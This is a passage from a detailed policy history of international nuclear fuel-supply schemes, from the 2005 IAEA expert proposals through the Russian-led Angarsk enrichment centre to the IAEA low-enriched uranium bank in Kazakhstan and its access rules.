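The group judged each option mainly by its non-proliferation value and its assurance of supply. Non-proliferation value meant how well an arrangement prevented diversion of uranium, theft, leaks of technology, a secret second plant, and a "breakout", in which the host country throws out its partners and runs the plant alone. Assurance of supply depended on whether customers could believe the guarantee and afford the fuel. The experts also considered whether to put a plant in a country that already had the technology, in one that did not, or in a zone where the host's legal powers were limited. Access to the technology ranged from none, through knowing how to operate or maintain the machines, to full knowledge.

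The report did not score the options, partly because a feature that helped on one criterion could hurt on another. A supplier's right to veto re-exports, for example, makes misuse harder but the supply less dependable. Siting involved a similar tradeoff. The report linked breakout and secret plants to hosts that did not already have the technology, so the safest place for a joint plant was a country that did, but building it there would leave the existing suppliers in charge.

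The group drew on two precedents, Urenco and Eurodif. It thought Urenco's model suited partners that had each developed their own technology, and Eurodif's suited partners that had not. It credited Eurodif with giving its European partners "irrevocable security of supply". It noted that Iran had recovered most of its investment, but its account of Eurodif's difficulties left out France's refusal to deliver fuel to Iran, the event most likely to worry a new customer.

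The experts accepted that the market already met most of the need. Over two years, one Finnish power station had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies. The experts also listed reasons why countries wanted their own plants, including prestige, industrial spin-offs, income from selling enrichment, and doubts about foreign suppliers. A fuel guarantee addresses only the last of these.

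The report did not fully adopt ElBaradei's original idea of allowing only multinational plants. Article IV of the NPT recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the group concluded that a binding rule against national plants would change the bargain behind the treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons would probably accept such a rule only if it applied to everyone and the nuclear powers had done more to disarm. The group therefore recommended voluntary steps, starting with long-term contracts and supply guarantees backed by the IAEA, with joint plants to follow later.

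### The proposals of 2005–2007

Governments and private groups then proposed many plans. In *International Uranium Enrichment Center in Angarsk*, Ruchkin counts thirteen between September 2005 and June 2007. He worked for the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, and was affiliated with Russia's nuclear agency. The main plans differed over who would own the uranium or the plant, who would decide when a customer could get fuel, and what the customer had to give up.

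| Proposal | Owner | Who decides on release | What the recipient gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reserve, 2005 | United States | United States | Enrichment and reprocessing |
| Six-nation concept, 2006 | Supplier companies and governments | The IAEA triggers the mechanism, and suppliers deliver | Enrichment |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative's fuel bank, 2006 | IAEA | IAEA | Enrichment, in the original offer |
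| German plant, 2006–2007 | An international enterprise under the IAEA | IAEA | No ban on enrichment in Ruchkin's summary |
| Russian centres, 2006–2007 | A joint company, with a Russian majority at Angarsk | Russia runs the centre, and members have guaranteed access | Accounts differ |

France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and the United States presented the six-nation concept in June 2006. If a political dispute stopped a delivery, the IAEA would check that the customer had not broken its non-proliferation duties and then help it find another supplier. Reserves of enriched uranium would be the last resort. The American envoy to the IAEA told Arms Control Today that the scheme was for countries "who have chosen not to have enrichment capabilities". A customer in a dispute with one of the six would thus depend on the other five, including several close allies of that supplier.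 Britain suggested a partial remedy, "enrichment bonds", under which a government would promise in advance not to block exports.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American foundation co-chaired by the former senator Sam Nunn, tried to take the decision away from suppliers altogether. In September 2006 it offered the IAEA $50 million, financed by the investor Warren Buffett, for a uranium reserve that the Agency would own. The offer depended on other donors giving $100 million and on the IAEA approving the reserve within two years. Once the Agency had the uranium, no supplier could cancel the sale, though the country where it was stored could still obstruct its delivery.

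Germany's plan was the only one of these proposals that tried to directly address a host country's control over an enrichment plant. The IAEA would run a new one on extraterritorial land, outside the host's legal control. The plan came closer than the others to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, but nobody built the plant.

President Vladimir Putin proposed a network of international fuel centres in January 2006. Members would have access to enrichment services but not to the technology, according to the Arms Control Association. Sources disagree on whether members had to give up enrichment at home. Loukianova, in *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*, says the Angarsk centre's charter required it, while Ruchkin says the founding agreement between Russia and Kazakhstan imposed no specific non-proliferation limits. The agreement said the centre was mainly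 for countries not developing enrichment, which may explain the difference. Every country that had joined or agreed to join by 2008 had in practice stayed out of enrichment.

Iran received the most generous offer of the period. Six governments proposed a package that included a partnership in a Russian plant that could enrich all the uranium gas Iran produced, and a reserve of up to five years' fuel for Iran alone, supervised by the IAEA (UN Security Council, 2006). The governments wanted Iran to suspend its own enrichment, and it refused.

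### Suppliers and dependants

Most of the proposals came from countries that already sold fuel, as the International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament* (2010) points out, and most asked buyers not to make fuel themselves. At the IAEA's General Conference in September 2006, a German official openly said the aim was to persuade countries "to refrain from developing indigenous sensitive fuel cycle capabilities", according to SpaceWar's *World Powers Propose Nuclear Fuel Scheme To Avoid Proliferation*.

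Many developing countries saw the proposals as a plan to divide the world permanently into suppliers and dependants. Under the NPT they had already promised not to build nuclear weapons, while five countries kept theirs and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. They thought those five had done too little to keep that promise, and now the suppliers wanted another concession from the countries that had already made the larger one. Ruchkin reports that few potential customers, if any, were prepared to give up a right to peaceful technology, because a country with no use for enrichment today might need it later.

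Another objection, listed by Hibbs (2010) in *IAEA Meets on Iran, Syria, and Nuclear Fuel Bank*, was the loss of income from enrichment. A country with uranium mines can earn more by selling enriched uranium than by selling ore.

Supporters of the fuel bank replied that enrichment technology was dangerous whoever owned it. Corey Hinderstein, an NTI vice president quoted in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*, accepted that wanting an enrichment plant did not prove bad intentions. But she argued that a later government might misuse the plant, and that each new owner was another possible source of leaks or exports. The Khan leak supports her argument, which also applies to existing plants, yet the suppliers showed little interest in giving up national control of theirs.

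ElBaradei's longer plan had three stages, according to a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Governments would first guarantee fuel supply, then put all new enrichment and reprocessing under multilateral control, and finally convert existing plants as well. This would have answered the charge of discrimination, since every country would have been under the same rule. But the International Peace Institute found many countries unwilling to hand over such a sensitive industry, and the talks narrowed to fuel guarantees.

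### Dropping the demand to renounce enrichment

The proposals' supporters then dropped the condition that had caused most of the trouble. In June 2007 the IAEA's staff suggested that the rules for releasing fuel should be the same for every country, whatever its plans for enrichment. The Board would set the criteria in advance, and the director general would decide whether a request met them. This also eased a concern in the 2005 report that a customer relying on the IAEA would have to satisfy 35 governments instead of one, because those governments would vote on the rules before anyone knew which country would need fuel.

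Russia made a similar argument for the fuel reserve it planned at Angarsk. According to the IAEA's record, Russia told the agency's General Conference in September 2010 that using the reserve was voluntary and that "nothing was being imposed". The plan for the NTI-backed bank, issued that November, stated more explicitly that a right to fuel from the bank "shall not require giving up the right to establish or further develop" a national fuel industry.

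This answered the legal objection but removed much of the bank's power to prevent new enrichment plants. NTI had originally offered fuel security in exchange for not enriching. Under the 2010 text, a country could qualify for the bank and still build a plant, so the bank could discourage enrichment only by making it less necessary. The effect was probably small. The International Peace Institute noted that suppliers rarely cut off fuel for political reasons and that the market worked well, and it doubted that the politically feasible schemes would change many countries' plans.

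The Russian reserve and the IAEA bank also left a practical gap, because they guaranteed only enriched uranium. Reactors need finished fuel rods, which few companies can make for any given design. The 2007 framework had covered finished fuel because potential customers asked for it. The Azerbaijani news agency Trend pointed out that under the later arrangements a country could receive the uranium and then find nobody willing to turn it into rods.

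### The Board votes of 2009 and 2010

The IAEA's Board failed to agree on either plan in June 2009. Russia asked for a vote on its reserve plan that November and won by 23 to 8, with three abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Egypt, Malaysia, Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. Diplomats said some governments objected mainly because they had had too little time to consider the plan.

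Supporters of the IAEA's own bank had their $100 million by March 2009, but NTI's deadline had passed and the foundation was extending it a year at a time. Yukiya Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009, was less enthusiastic about the bank. Hibbs thought many developing countries would oppose it indefinitely, so its backers had nothing to gain by waiting, and they needed only a simple majority.

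On 3 December 2010 the Board approved the bank by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. The shift since the 2009 vote on the Russian reserve was smaller than it appears from the tallies, because none of the eight countries that had opposed the reserve voted for the bank. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. The other two abstentions came from Ecuador and Tunisia, which had not been members in 2009. India and Kenya moved from abstention to support.

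The public record contains little from the abstainers, and South Africa did not answer Horner's questions. Fox News' *IAEA Board Approves Nuclear Fuel Bank*, an Associated Press report, attributes the abstentions to a concern that fuel banks could limit countries' rights to a full civilian programme. Three of the six had a direct interest in those rights, because Argentina and Brazil had enrichment programmes and South Africa had once run one. Ecuador and Tunisia did not, so they were more likely defending the rights on principle.

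Pakistan's stated reason was its objection to the conditions for using the bank, which only countries with a clean non-proliferation record could meet, and its ambassador told the Board that his country had to "disassociate" itself from them, according to AFP's *UN watchdog approves nuclear fuel bank* (2010). India, also a nuclear-armed country outside the NPT, could not have drawn on the bank either, because it had not put all its civilian plants under safeguards. But it voted in favour and said it wanted to take part as a supplier. By then the United States had eased its restrictions on nuclear trade with India but had not done the same for Pakistan.

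An American official told Horner that the United States cared most about preventing proliferation, while some other supporters saw the bank only as insurance. Iran was not on the Board. Its envoy, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, called the bank "a new problem", which the Associated Press took as a reference to Iran's exclusion over doubts about its nuclear programme.

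## 2007–2026: the Angarsk enrichment centre under Russian majority ownership

In May 2007, before the IAEA's Board had agreed on fuel guarantees, Russia signed an agreement with Kazakhstan to found the International Uranium Enrichment Centre (IUEC) at Angarsk. It registered the company that September. Despite its name, the centre owns no centrifuges. It is a joint-stock company under Russian law that takes enrichment orders from its shareholders and passes them to Russian enrichment plants.

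Russia described the plan in a letter circulated as the IAEA's *Communication received from the Resident Representative of the Russian Federation* (2007). Each member government names an organisation to hold its shares. The shareholders get guaranteed access to enrichment but not to the technology, as Putin had proposed, and they receive a portion of any profit.

Kazakhstan had about 20% of the world's uranium ore but no enrichment plant, and its state uranium company, Kazatomprom, wanted to earn more than the price of the raw material. *Kazakhstan signs agreement on creation of International Uranium Enrichment Center* (US Embassy Astana, 2007) notes that the ban on sharing technology served both to meet non-proliferation standards and to keep Kazatomprom from becoming a competitor to Russia's own enrichment industry. Members could stockpile enriched uranium at the centre only with the approval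 of the IAEA and the Russian government.

### A company without a plant

American officials who visited Angarsk in July 2009 considered it the least sensitive of Russia's four enrichment plants, according to US Embassy Moscow's *Cablegate* (2009). It was the only one in a city open to outsiders, and it did no research on new centrifuges. Its managers said it had never made highly enriched uranium. The visitors saw a small part of one centrifuge hall.

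IUEC members send uranium to Russian plants and get it back enriched. Ruchkin called this arrangement a "black box", but members have less control than ETC's customers, who run the sealed machines themselves.

The founders expected the centre to own some enrichment capacity eventually. Ruchkin (2007), in *International Uranium Enrichment Centre (IUEC) in Angarsk (Russia)*, thought the Angarsk plant could exchange part of its capacity for IUEC shares once the plant became a company itself. In August 2009 officials from Tenex, the Russian state company that sells enrichment abroad, told American diplomats that the IUEC might buy shares in the plant if it won enough orders. Russia would have needed special rules for that purchase because it restricts foreign investment in "strategic enterprises" such as the plant. Neither plan seems to have gone ahead. In October 2026 the World Nuclear Association's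 *Russia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2026) still described the centre as arranging access to Russian plants rather than operating one.

### What a 10% share bought

Members owned very little and paid very little for it. The company's entire capital was 26 million roubles, slightly less than $1 million in 2009, so Kazakhstan's 10% cost less than $100,000. Ukraine paid 2.6 million roubles for its 10%, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials reported in October 2010 in *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2010). That January, the panel's *Ukraine is finally joining the Angarsk center* (2010) had estimated $200 million, a price that would have made sense only for a share of machinery.

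Each member got a seat on the board, dividends in proportion to its shares and priority for its orders. Countries outside the company could also buy enrichment through it. Tenex officials called the centre a political project meant to test whether multinational fuel arrangements could work, and diplomats concluded that Russia was offering no real commercial incentive to join. Tenex hoped for contracts of 500,000 to 600,000 SWU a year, about a fifth of the Angarsk plant's capacity and enough for four or five large reactors, though Ukraine alone had 15 reactors.

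Before its first contract as a member of the IUEC, Ukraine bought finished Russian fuel, with the cost of enrichment included in the price. Under the contract, it would send its own natural uranium to the IUEC for enrichment, and TVEL, the fuel company of the state nuclear corporation Rosatom, would make the fuel assemblies. World Nuclear News' *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre* (2012) reported that Ukraine's shareholding in the centre would get it a better price. But Rosatom's companies would still enrich the uranium and make the fuel, so Ukraine was no less dependent on Russia than before.

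### Russia's share: 90%, 70% or 51%

Published figures for Russia's share range from 51% to 90%, because some are for the share it owned at the time and others are for the share it planned to keep. Rosatom sold each newcomer 10% from its own holding.

| Date | Russia | Kazakhstan | Ukraine | Armenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 90% | 10% | none | none |
| October 2010 | 80% | 10% | 10% | none |
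| May 2012 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Ruchkin wrote that Russia would never own less than 51% of the centre, however many countries joined, while Tenex put the minimum at 50% plus one share. In the American cable, diplomats also reported that Russia already owned 51% in August 2009. Only Kazakhstan had bought any shares by then, so the diplomats had probably confused the planned minimum with the actual holding.

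Russia could therefore have sold another 19%, but it found no buyers. It approached Japan, South Korea, China, South Africa and several European countries, according to Loukianova. Uzbekistan declined, and a government source said it had "its own vision of the matter". Rosatom officials reportedly offered India a stake in 2007, but the Russian government then made NPT membership a condition, which ruled India out. Tenex particularly wanted members from outside the former Soviet Union so the centre would not look like a regional club, but all four members are former Soviet republics.

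### What the small partners could block

Kazakhstan's strongest right was a veto over new members. The founding agreement required a new member to have agreements with both founding governments, so Kazakhstan could keep a country out with only 10% of the shares. Russia approved Ukraine's entry in February 2009, and Kazakhstan followed in January 2010. Armenia signed with Russia in February 2008 but did not get its shares until 2012. Tenex blamed the delay on slow paperwork in Kazakhstan, so there is no sign that Kazakhstan used its veto to bargain. Ukraine and Armenia do not seem to have had a similar say over later applicants.

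The agreement also created a joint commission to settle disputes, with the same number of members from each country, whatever its shareholding. The IAEA may attend as an observer. The commission looks like Urenco's Joint Committee, but no account of the Angarsk commission lists any decision that needs its consent, and Russia called it "advisory" in its letter to the IAEA. By August 2009 it had not met for a year.

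None of the accounts gives the voting thresholds in the company's charter. Under general Russian company law, a simple majority settles most matters, but changing a charter or winding up a company takes three-quarters of the votes present at a shareholders' meeting. If the IUEC follows that rule, its small partners could not block anything before 2012, because Russia had at least 80%. Since then they have held 30% between them, so they can block these two kinds of decision if all three vote against. If one of them stays away, Russia has 70 of the 90 votes present, or 78%, and can change the charter even if the other two object.

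Even a working blocking minority would not have applied to the decisions that matter most to a customer. Russian state companies do the enriching and decide how much capacity to set aside, and the Russian government controls exports. Russian officials also ran the IUEC. In 2009 its board chairman was a deputy director of Tenex, which sells Russian enrichment, so an executive of the seller was in charge of buying enrichment for the members.

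### The 120-tonne reserve

The IUEC also looks after the fuel reserve that the IAEA's Board approved in November 2009. The reserve consists of 120 tonnes of LEU, enriched to no more than 4.95%, which the IAEA valued at about $250 million in 2010. Russia supplied the uranium and pays for storage, security and safeguards. It had filled the reserve by November 2010, and the agreement took effect in February 2011, according to the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*.

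A country that cannot buy fuel for political reasons can apply to the IAEA, even if it is not a shareholder in the IUEC. Harvey (2010) explains the conditions in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*. The IAEA must certify that the country has diverted no nuclear material from peaceful use, and the Board must have no open safeguards case against it. A country that lost its supply for not paying its bills does not qualify. If the request meets these conditions, the director general can order a release without asking the Board first, and Russia must provide the uranium. The country pays the market price, which goes towards refilling the reserve.

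On paper, Russia cannot refuse a shipment the IAEA requests. Its 2007 letter also promised export rules that would guarantee these shipments. Grigory Berdennikov, its ambassador to the agency, said of the director general's decision that "no one can interfere with this process".

The IAEA's director general can order a release, but only Russian officials can carry it out, and the published summaries of the agreement mention no penalty if they do not. Russia owns the uranium until it transfers ownership to the IAEA. During the negotiations, Tenex wanted to make the transfer at the port of St Petersburg. On those terms, the uranium would have to travel from Siberia across most of Russia before the IAEA owned it. The IAEA wanted delivery straight to the customer, which Rosatom said would break Russian customs and banking rules.

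No account records a release from the reserve, so Russia has never had to respond to an unwelcome request. World Nuclear News' *Go-ahead for nuclear fuel reserve* called it unclear how the reserve would work in difficult political circumstances. The reserve would be most useful to a country that Western suppliers had cut off, since a country cut off by Russia would have to rely on Russia to deliver the replacement.

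IAEA inspectors do not necessarily check the enrichment plant itself. Russia put the plant on the list of sites the agency may inspect, but in 2009 they planned to inspect the reserve and any uranium the IUEC owned first. Rosatom told American diplomats that inspecting a plant in a country that already had nuclear weapons would be "a big waste of money".

### Kazakhstan's other joint venture

Kazakhstan had a much larger stake in a company with a nearly identical name, the Uranium Enrichment Centre (UEC). Kazatomprom and Tenex founded it as equal partners in October 2006, according to *Russia's OJSC UEIP will take part in Russian-Kazakh project center*, a notice from Kazakhstan's stock exchange. The partners considered adding capacity at Angarsk but put the plan on hold in 2010, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture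 with Russia* explains. The UEC relied instead on Russia's largest enrichment plant, at Novouralsk in the Urals, and came to own 25% of it plus one share.

Under the three-quarters rule, 25% plus one share is the smallest holding that can block a change to the plant's charter. But Kazatomprom owned only half of the UEC and could not cast the blocking vote without its Russian partner, much as Iran could not direct Sofidif's votes in Eurodif.

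In 2020 Kazatomprom sold its half of the UEC, less one share, to TVEL for 6.25 billion roubles, or about $100 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakh-Russian enrichment JV completes share sale*. This was about 2,400 times what 10% of the IUEC had cost, far more than inflation can explain. The difference is that the UEC stake represented about an eighth of a working plant, while the IUEC stake represented a seat on a board.

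Kazatomprom kept the single share to preserve its right to buy enrichment on terms already agreed with TVEL, according to AKIpress' *Kazatomprom seeks to sell 50% of shares to Russia* (2020). Neftegaz.RU reported regular deliveries of LEU after the sale from Novouralsk to Kazakhstan's fuel factory at Ust-Kamenogorsk, under a contract with the UEC. Kazakhstan's access therefore depended on the contract, so it lost little by giving up the rest of its shares.

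### Ukraine's stake after 2014 and 2022

Ukraine remained a member of the IUEC after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. In May 2016 a Ukrainian nuclear manager took part in a press conference for the centre's anniversary, according to Rosatom (2016). Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia, Ukraine plan to sign new contract on uranium supplies* reported the next year that, according to the centre's director, Gleb Yefremov, the members had renewed the founding agreement for ten years and a three-year contract with Ukraine was due that summer. He attributed the contract's short term to uncertain uranium prices and did not mention the conflict. In August 2019 the Ukrainian cabinet issued a decree giving a new statute to Nuclear Fuel, the state concern that holds Ukraine's shares in the centre.

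Ukraine cut its nuclear ties with Russia after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Its nuclear regulator ended the two countries' safety agreements that June, according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine terminates Russia nuclear agreements*. In August the government cancelled a 1993 agreement on atomic energy, according to TASS's *Ukraine withdraws from agreement on cooperation in atomic energy with Russia*. Rosatom, the IUEC's majority owner, was listed first on a Ukrainian sanctions list of February 2023.

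By then Ukraine had other suppliers. Energoatom, the state company that runs its reactors, stopped using Russian fuel and now buys fuel assemblies from Westinghouse, which makes them with uranium enriched by Urenco. In June 2026 the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine (2026) announced that Britain would provide £210 million of finance over two years for more of Urenco's uranium. There is no report that Russia ever withheld enrichment from Ukraine through the IUEC. Ukraine was able to stop buying because it had these other suppliers, and the stake it left behind had cost it less than $100,000.

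It is unclear what has happened to Ukraine's 10% stake. No public source reports that Ukraine has sold or renounced it, or that Russia has confiscated it. The World Nuclear Association noted in October 2026 that the IUEC's website still listed Ukraine's Nuclear Fuel as a member, alongside Rosatom, Kazatomprom and the Armenian nuclear power plant. Public sources also do not show whether any government has imposed sanctions on the centre itself, or how much enrichment it still arranges for Kazakhstan and Armenia. The ten-year renewal that Yefremov announced runs out in 2027.

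## 2010–2019: how the IAEA fuel bank in Kazakhstan was set up and who may draw on it

Unlike the Angarsk reserve, the fuel bank that the Board approved in December 2010 has always belonged to the IAEA, though Kazakhstan's officials guard it. The uranium is stored in a warehouse at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen (formerly Ust-Kamenogorsk), a city of almost 300,000 people in north-eastern Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan offered the site in 2011 and signed a host agreement in 2015, and the plant's staff run the warehouse.

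The stock contains 90 tonnes of uranium, stored in 60 steel cylinders as uranium hexafluoride, a waxy solid at room temperature that keeps for many years. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, an article in the IAEA's magazine, this is typically enough for the whole core of a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor. It would also cover three reloads, because operators replace only part of the core at a time.

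The IAEA's audited accounts, *The Agency's Financial Statements for 2024* (2025), list 63 tonnes enriched to 4.95% and 27 tonnes enriched to 1.6%. Most working reactors need fuel close to the higher grade. The lower grade is useful for a new reactor's first core, where some of the fuel must behave as if it had already burned for a year or two. A fuel factory can also blend the two, and equal parts give about 3.3%. The two grades suit the customers that American officials had in mind. One official told Horner that the bank was for countries whose nuclear programmes were "just starting out", and that it would hold too little fuel to matter to India.

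### Who paid, and what they got

IAEA official Zoryana Vovchok lists, in a 2011 volume edited by Yudin, what governments pledged to match NTI's money. The last column of this table shows how the bank's rules apply to each donor.

| Donor | Contribution | Could it draw on the bank? |
|---|---|---|
| NTI, with Warren Buffett's money | $50 million | No, it is a private foundation |
| United States | $49.54 million | No, it is a recognised nuclear-weapon state |
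| European Union | Up to €25 million | Its members without nuclear weapons could |
| United Arab Emirates | $10 million | Yes |
| Kuwait | $10 million | Only if it builds a power reactor |
| Norway | $5 million | Only if it builds a power reactor |
| Kazakhstan | The site, for a rent of one euro a year, and some costs | Only once it has a working power reactor |

The money had to pay for the uranium, cylinders, transport and storage. In 2015 the IAEA expected it to cover the first ten years of operation as well. The IAEA's regular budget covers none of the cost, so governments that disliked the idea do not have to pay for it.

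Unlike Eurodif's shareholders, the bank's donors received neither votes nor a right to buy fuel. NTI's only conditions were the matching money and the Board's approval, and it left the bank's structure, location and rules of access to the IAEA and its members. The United States and several EU countries helped write those rules as members of the Board, but they would have had seats without donating.

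Donors also made little use of their informal influence. Rauf (2015), a former IAEA official, complained that the agency's staff did not seem to have shown the Board a detailed financial plan. He also complained that they had cited confidentiality when governments asked how the agency would buy the uranium. He thought the Board and the donors had neglected their duty to insist on answers, and suggested that donors consider an independent audit.

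### The purchases and deliveries of 2019

Rauf expected the uranium, cylinders and transport equipment to cost at least $130 million. He advised the IAEA to buy directly from governments, because buying from companies or traders carried more risk of corruption, legal claims and conditions on resale. The IAEA instead held an open tender, and in 2018 it signed contracts with the companies Orano of France and Kazatomprom of Kazakhstan. It was the agency's largest purchase ever, but uranium was cheap at the time. The stock is recorded in the accounts at its cost of €55 million, or roughly $60 million at the 2019 exchange rate.

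Orano's 32 cylinders arrived on 17 October 2019, and the bank opened that day. They had travelled for more than four weeks, by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and by train to Oskemen. Kazatomprom's 28 cylinders followed on 10 December. Kazakhstan had mined that uranium, but a Russian plant had enriched it, so both shipments reached the bank through Russia.

The low price left the bank with spare money. At the end of 2024 its fund held about €16 million in addition to the uranium. Running the bank cost €0.7 million that year, and the fund took in €0.6 million. According to Jawerth, the original pledges should last until 2036, but at the 2024 rate of spending they would last longer. The IAEA also moved about €7.9 million out of the fund in 2024. Some of that was probably unspent money returned to donors or transferred to other projects, because the agency's refunds and transfers of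 unspent contributions across all its programmes came to €9.9 million.

### Who can get fuel, and who decides

Only a member government of the IAEA can make a request, and only for a nuclear power plant. "Exceptional circumstances" must have disrupted the plant's supply of LEU, by affecting either the availability of the uranium or its transfer. The government must also have failed to find LEU on the market, from another government or by any other means. A 2009 draft excluded disruptions with commercial, technical or non-proliferation causes. The present wording gives the IAEA more room for judgment, although a country that lost its supplier by not paying would gain little, since the bank requires payment before shipping.

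The safeguards conditions are stricter. The country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all the nuclear material on its territory. As at Angarsk, the IAEA's latest annual safeguards report must also show no diversion by the country, and the country must have no open case before the Board.

The director general decides whether a request meets these conditions and must keep the Board informed, but the Board does not vote on it. The Board set the conditions and approved a model supply agreement in advance. It still has some indirect power, because a country is ineligible while the Board is considering a safeguards issue about it. Governments that distrusted a country could keep it out by keeping the issue open, though they would need a real safeguards question to begin with.

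The director general's original draft would have let more countries use the bank. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2009), Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, pointed out that it required safeguards only on the uranium from the bank. Nuclear-armed countries, including those outside the NPT, could then have used the bank while keeping weapons plants closed to inspectors, which the 2010 rules prevent.

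The rules still leave a smaller gap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that countries do not need an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared sites. Without one, the IAEA can say that a country has not diverted its declared material, but it can say much less about what the country may be hiding. Iran would probably have met all the safeguards conditions in 2001, a year before its secret enrichment work became public. Requiring an Additional Protocol would have improved the test but shut out countries that see the protocol as optional, whose doubts about the bank were already hard to overcome.

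### What the recipient agrees to

The purchasing government signs a supply agreement with the IAEA and pays the full cost of replacing the uranium. Modern Power Systems reported in 2010 that it would pay the market price at the time of supply. That price is close to the replacement cost unless prices change before the IAEA buys the replacement.

The bank does not protect anyone from high prices. The IAEA paid €782 a kilogram for the 4.95% uranium, and at the end of 2024 the spot price was €4,284. At that price, replacing the whole stock would have cost nearly €300 million.

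The model agreement allows the recipient to use the uranium only as fuel for the power plant that lost its supply, and the recipient must keep it there unless the IAEA agrees to another place. The recipient may not use it for weapons or any other military purpose, and needs the IAEA's consent to enrich it further, send it abroad or reprocess the used fuel. The same control covers any plutonium that forms in the fuel and any that later forms from that plutonium. Customers of the bank accept this rule before they receive any uranium, whereas Urenco's partners argued for more than two years over Brazil's plutonium. If the recipient breaks the agreement, the IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council.

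Rauf considered these terms stricter than any country's export controls, but some supplier governments also wanted a "flag", which would have required the IAEA to get their consent before passing on uranium that came from them. The IAEA's staff refused, because a supplier could then have blocked the deliveries the bank existed to make. But the model agreement does subject the uranium to whatever conditions the IAEA needs in order to meet its obligations to the countries that mined or processed it. The effect of this clause depends on what the IAEA promised its suppliers.

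### A country with one reactor

Suppose a country has a single 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor and buys all its enriched uranium from one foreign company. A company in a different country makes the uranium into fuel. The enrichment company's government then bans exports to this customer for political reasons. The reactor can run for perhaps a year on the fuel already in its core before it needs the next reload.

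A government that wants uranium from the bank first has to try other sellers. If a French or Chinese company will supply it, even at a much higher price, the government can't use the bank. If every seller refuses, the government applies to the IAEA's director general, who checks the latest safeguards report and whether the country has a case before the Board. He tells the Board about the request and, if it qualifies, the IAEA and the government sign the supply agreement.

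A third of the bank's stock, about 30 tonnes, would make one reactor reload. If the fuel factory wants all of it at 4.95% enrichment, the plant at Oskemen prepares 20 cylinders. At December 2024 prices, the buying government would owe about €129 million for uranium that cost the IAEA €23 million. The government must pay before the cylinders leave, at a time when its relations with at least one major supplier are bad.

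According to Rauf, a country that draws on the bank becomes the owner of the uranium at Oskemen and is then responsible for transport and liable for accidents. The cylinders leave by train through Russia or China. If the fuel factory is in western Europe, the journey could take about four weeks, as the journey from there to Oskemen did in 2019.

The factory then turns the hexafluoride into a powder, presses it into pellets, seals the pellets in metal tubes and bundles the tubes into fuel assemblies. The bank does not supply or pay for any of this work. In this example the country still has its contract with the factory, so the bank has solved the problem. If a single company had provided both the enrichment and the assemblies, the country would have the uranium but no fuel. It would need another manufacturer with a design that fits the reactor, and its regulator would have to approve the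 change, which can take years. Many countries with Russian-built reactors have bought both enrichment and assemblies from Russia, as Ukraine used to.

The IAEA would use the €129 million to buy replacement uranium. Its first purchase took about a year or more from contract to final delivery, so for some time the bank would hold only 33 tonnes at the higher grade, enough for one more reload of the same kind. A third customer would receive mostly uranium enriched to 1.6%. The bank could therefore run short of the higher grade if one large exporter stopped selling to several countries at once. The first country's reactor would need fuel again within a year or two, and the government would have to reapply if it had not found a new supplier by then. The bank therefore gives a country a few years at most to find one.

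### The record so far

Nobody appears to have used the bank. In August 2024 the operator said that no country had asked for uranium since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* (2024). The IAEA's accounts support this. They show the same 60 cylinders that arrived in 2019, and the value of the stock was the same at the end of 2023 and 2024. If the IAEA had released uranium and replaced it at the new prices, the value would have jumped.

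The evidence about requests is weaker than the evidence about releases. A government would apply to the director general in Vienna, so the plant in Oskemen might never hear of an enquiry that he turned down, and the accounts would not show it. No such refusal has been publicly reported. Ulba Metallurgical Plant's *Mission complete* (2025) reports that a team of IAEA staff and outside experts reviewed the bank's safety and security in September 2025 and recommended some improvements. It does not mention any request.

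The IAEA always expected requests to be rare, so an unused bank is not necessarily a failed one. But critics predicted that it would have no customers. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* reported a 2010 remark by John Ritch, who led the World Nuclear Association. He said nobody had yet described a case in which governments would refuse fuel to a country that was keeping its promises, and the country would then seek fuel from the same governments through the IAEA. The second half of his objection is weak, because the IAEA now owns the uranium and its director general can release it without those governments' permission. The first half has held up better, since even Ukraine found willing suppliers when it gave up Russian fuel. Countries that could not find another seller would mostly be ones that other governments suspected of wanting a bomb, and many of those would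 fail the bank's safeguards conditions.

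## 2015–2026: host-state and transit-state leverage over the IAEA fuel bank

After the IAEA's director general orders a release, the uranium still has to leave Kazakhstan. The bank is in Oskemen, in the country's north-eastern corner, close to the Russian and Chinese borders. Kazakhstan's only coast is on the Caspian, and ships can leave that sea only through Russian canals. The IAEA has transit agreements only with Russia and China, and every cylinder now in the bank arrived through Russia.

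Kazakhstan's host state agreement of August 2015 and the transit agreements with Russia (June 2015) and China (April 2017) limit what the three governments may do. The agreements give the uranium strong protection against seizure, but they do much less for a customer whose reactor is running low on fuel and whose shipment is late.

### What Kazakhstan promised

Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the host state agreement and two technical agreements on 27 August 2015, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan, IAEA Sign Milestone Agreements for Kazakhstan to Host LEU Bank* (2015). The host state agreement came into force on 31 January 2017, and the IAEA published it as INFCIRC/916. Its text is also in the law that approved it, the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016).

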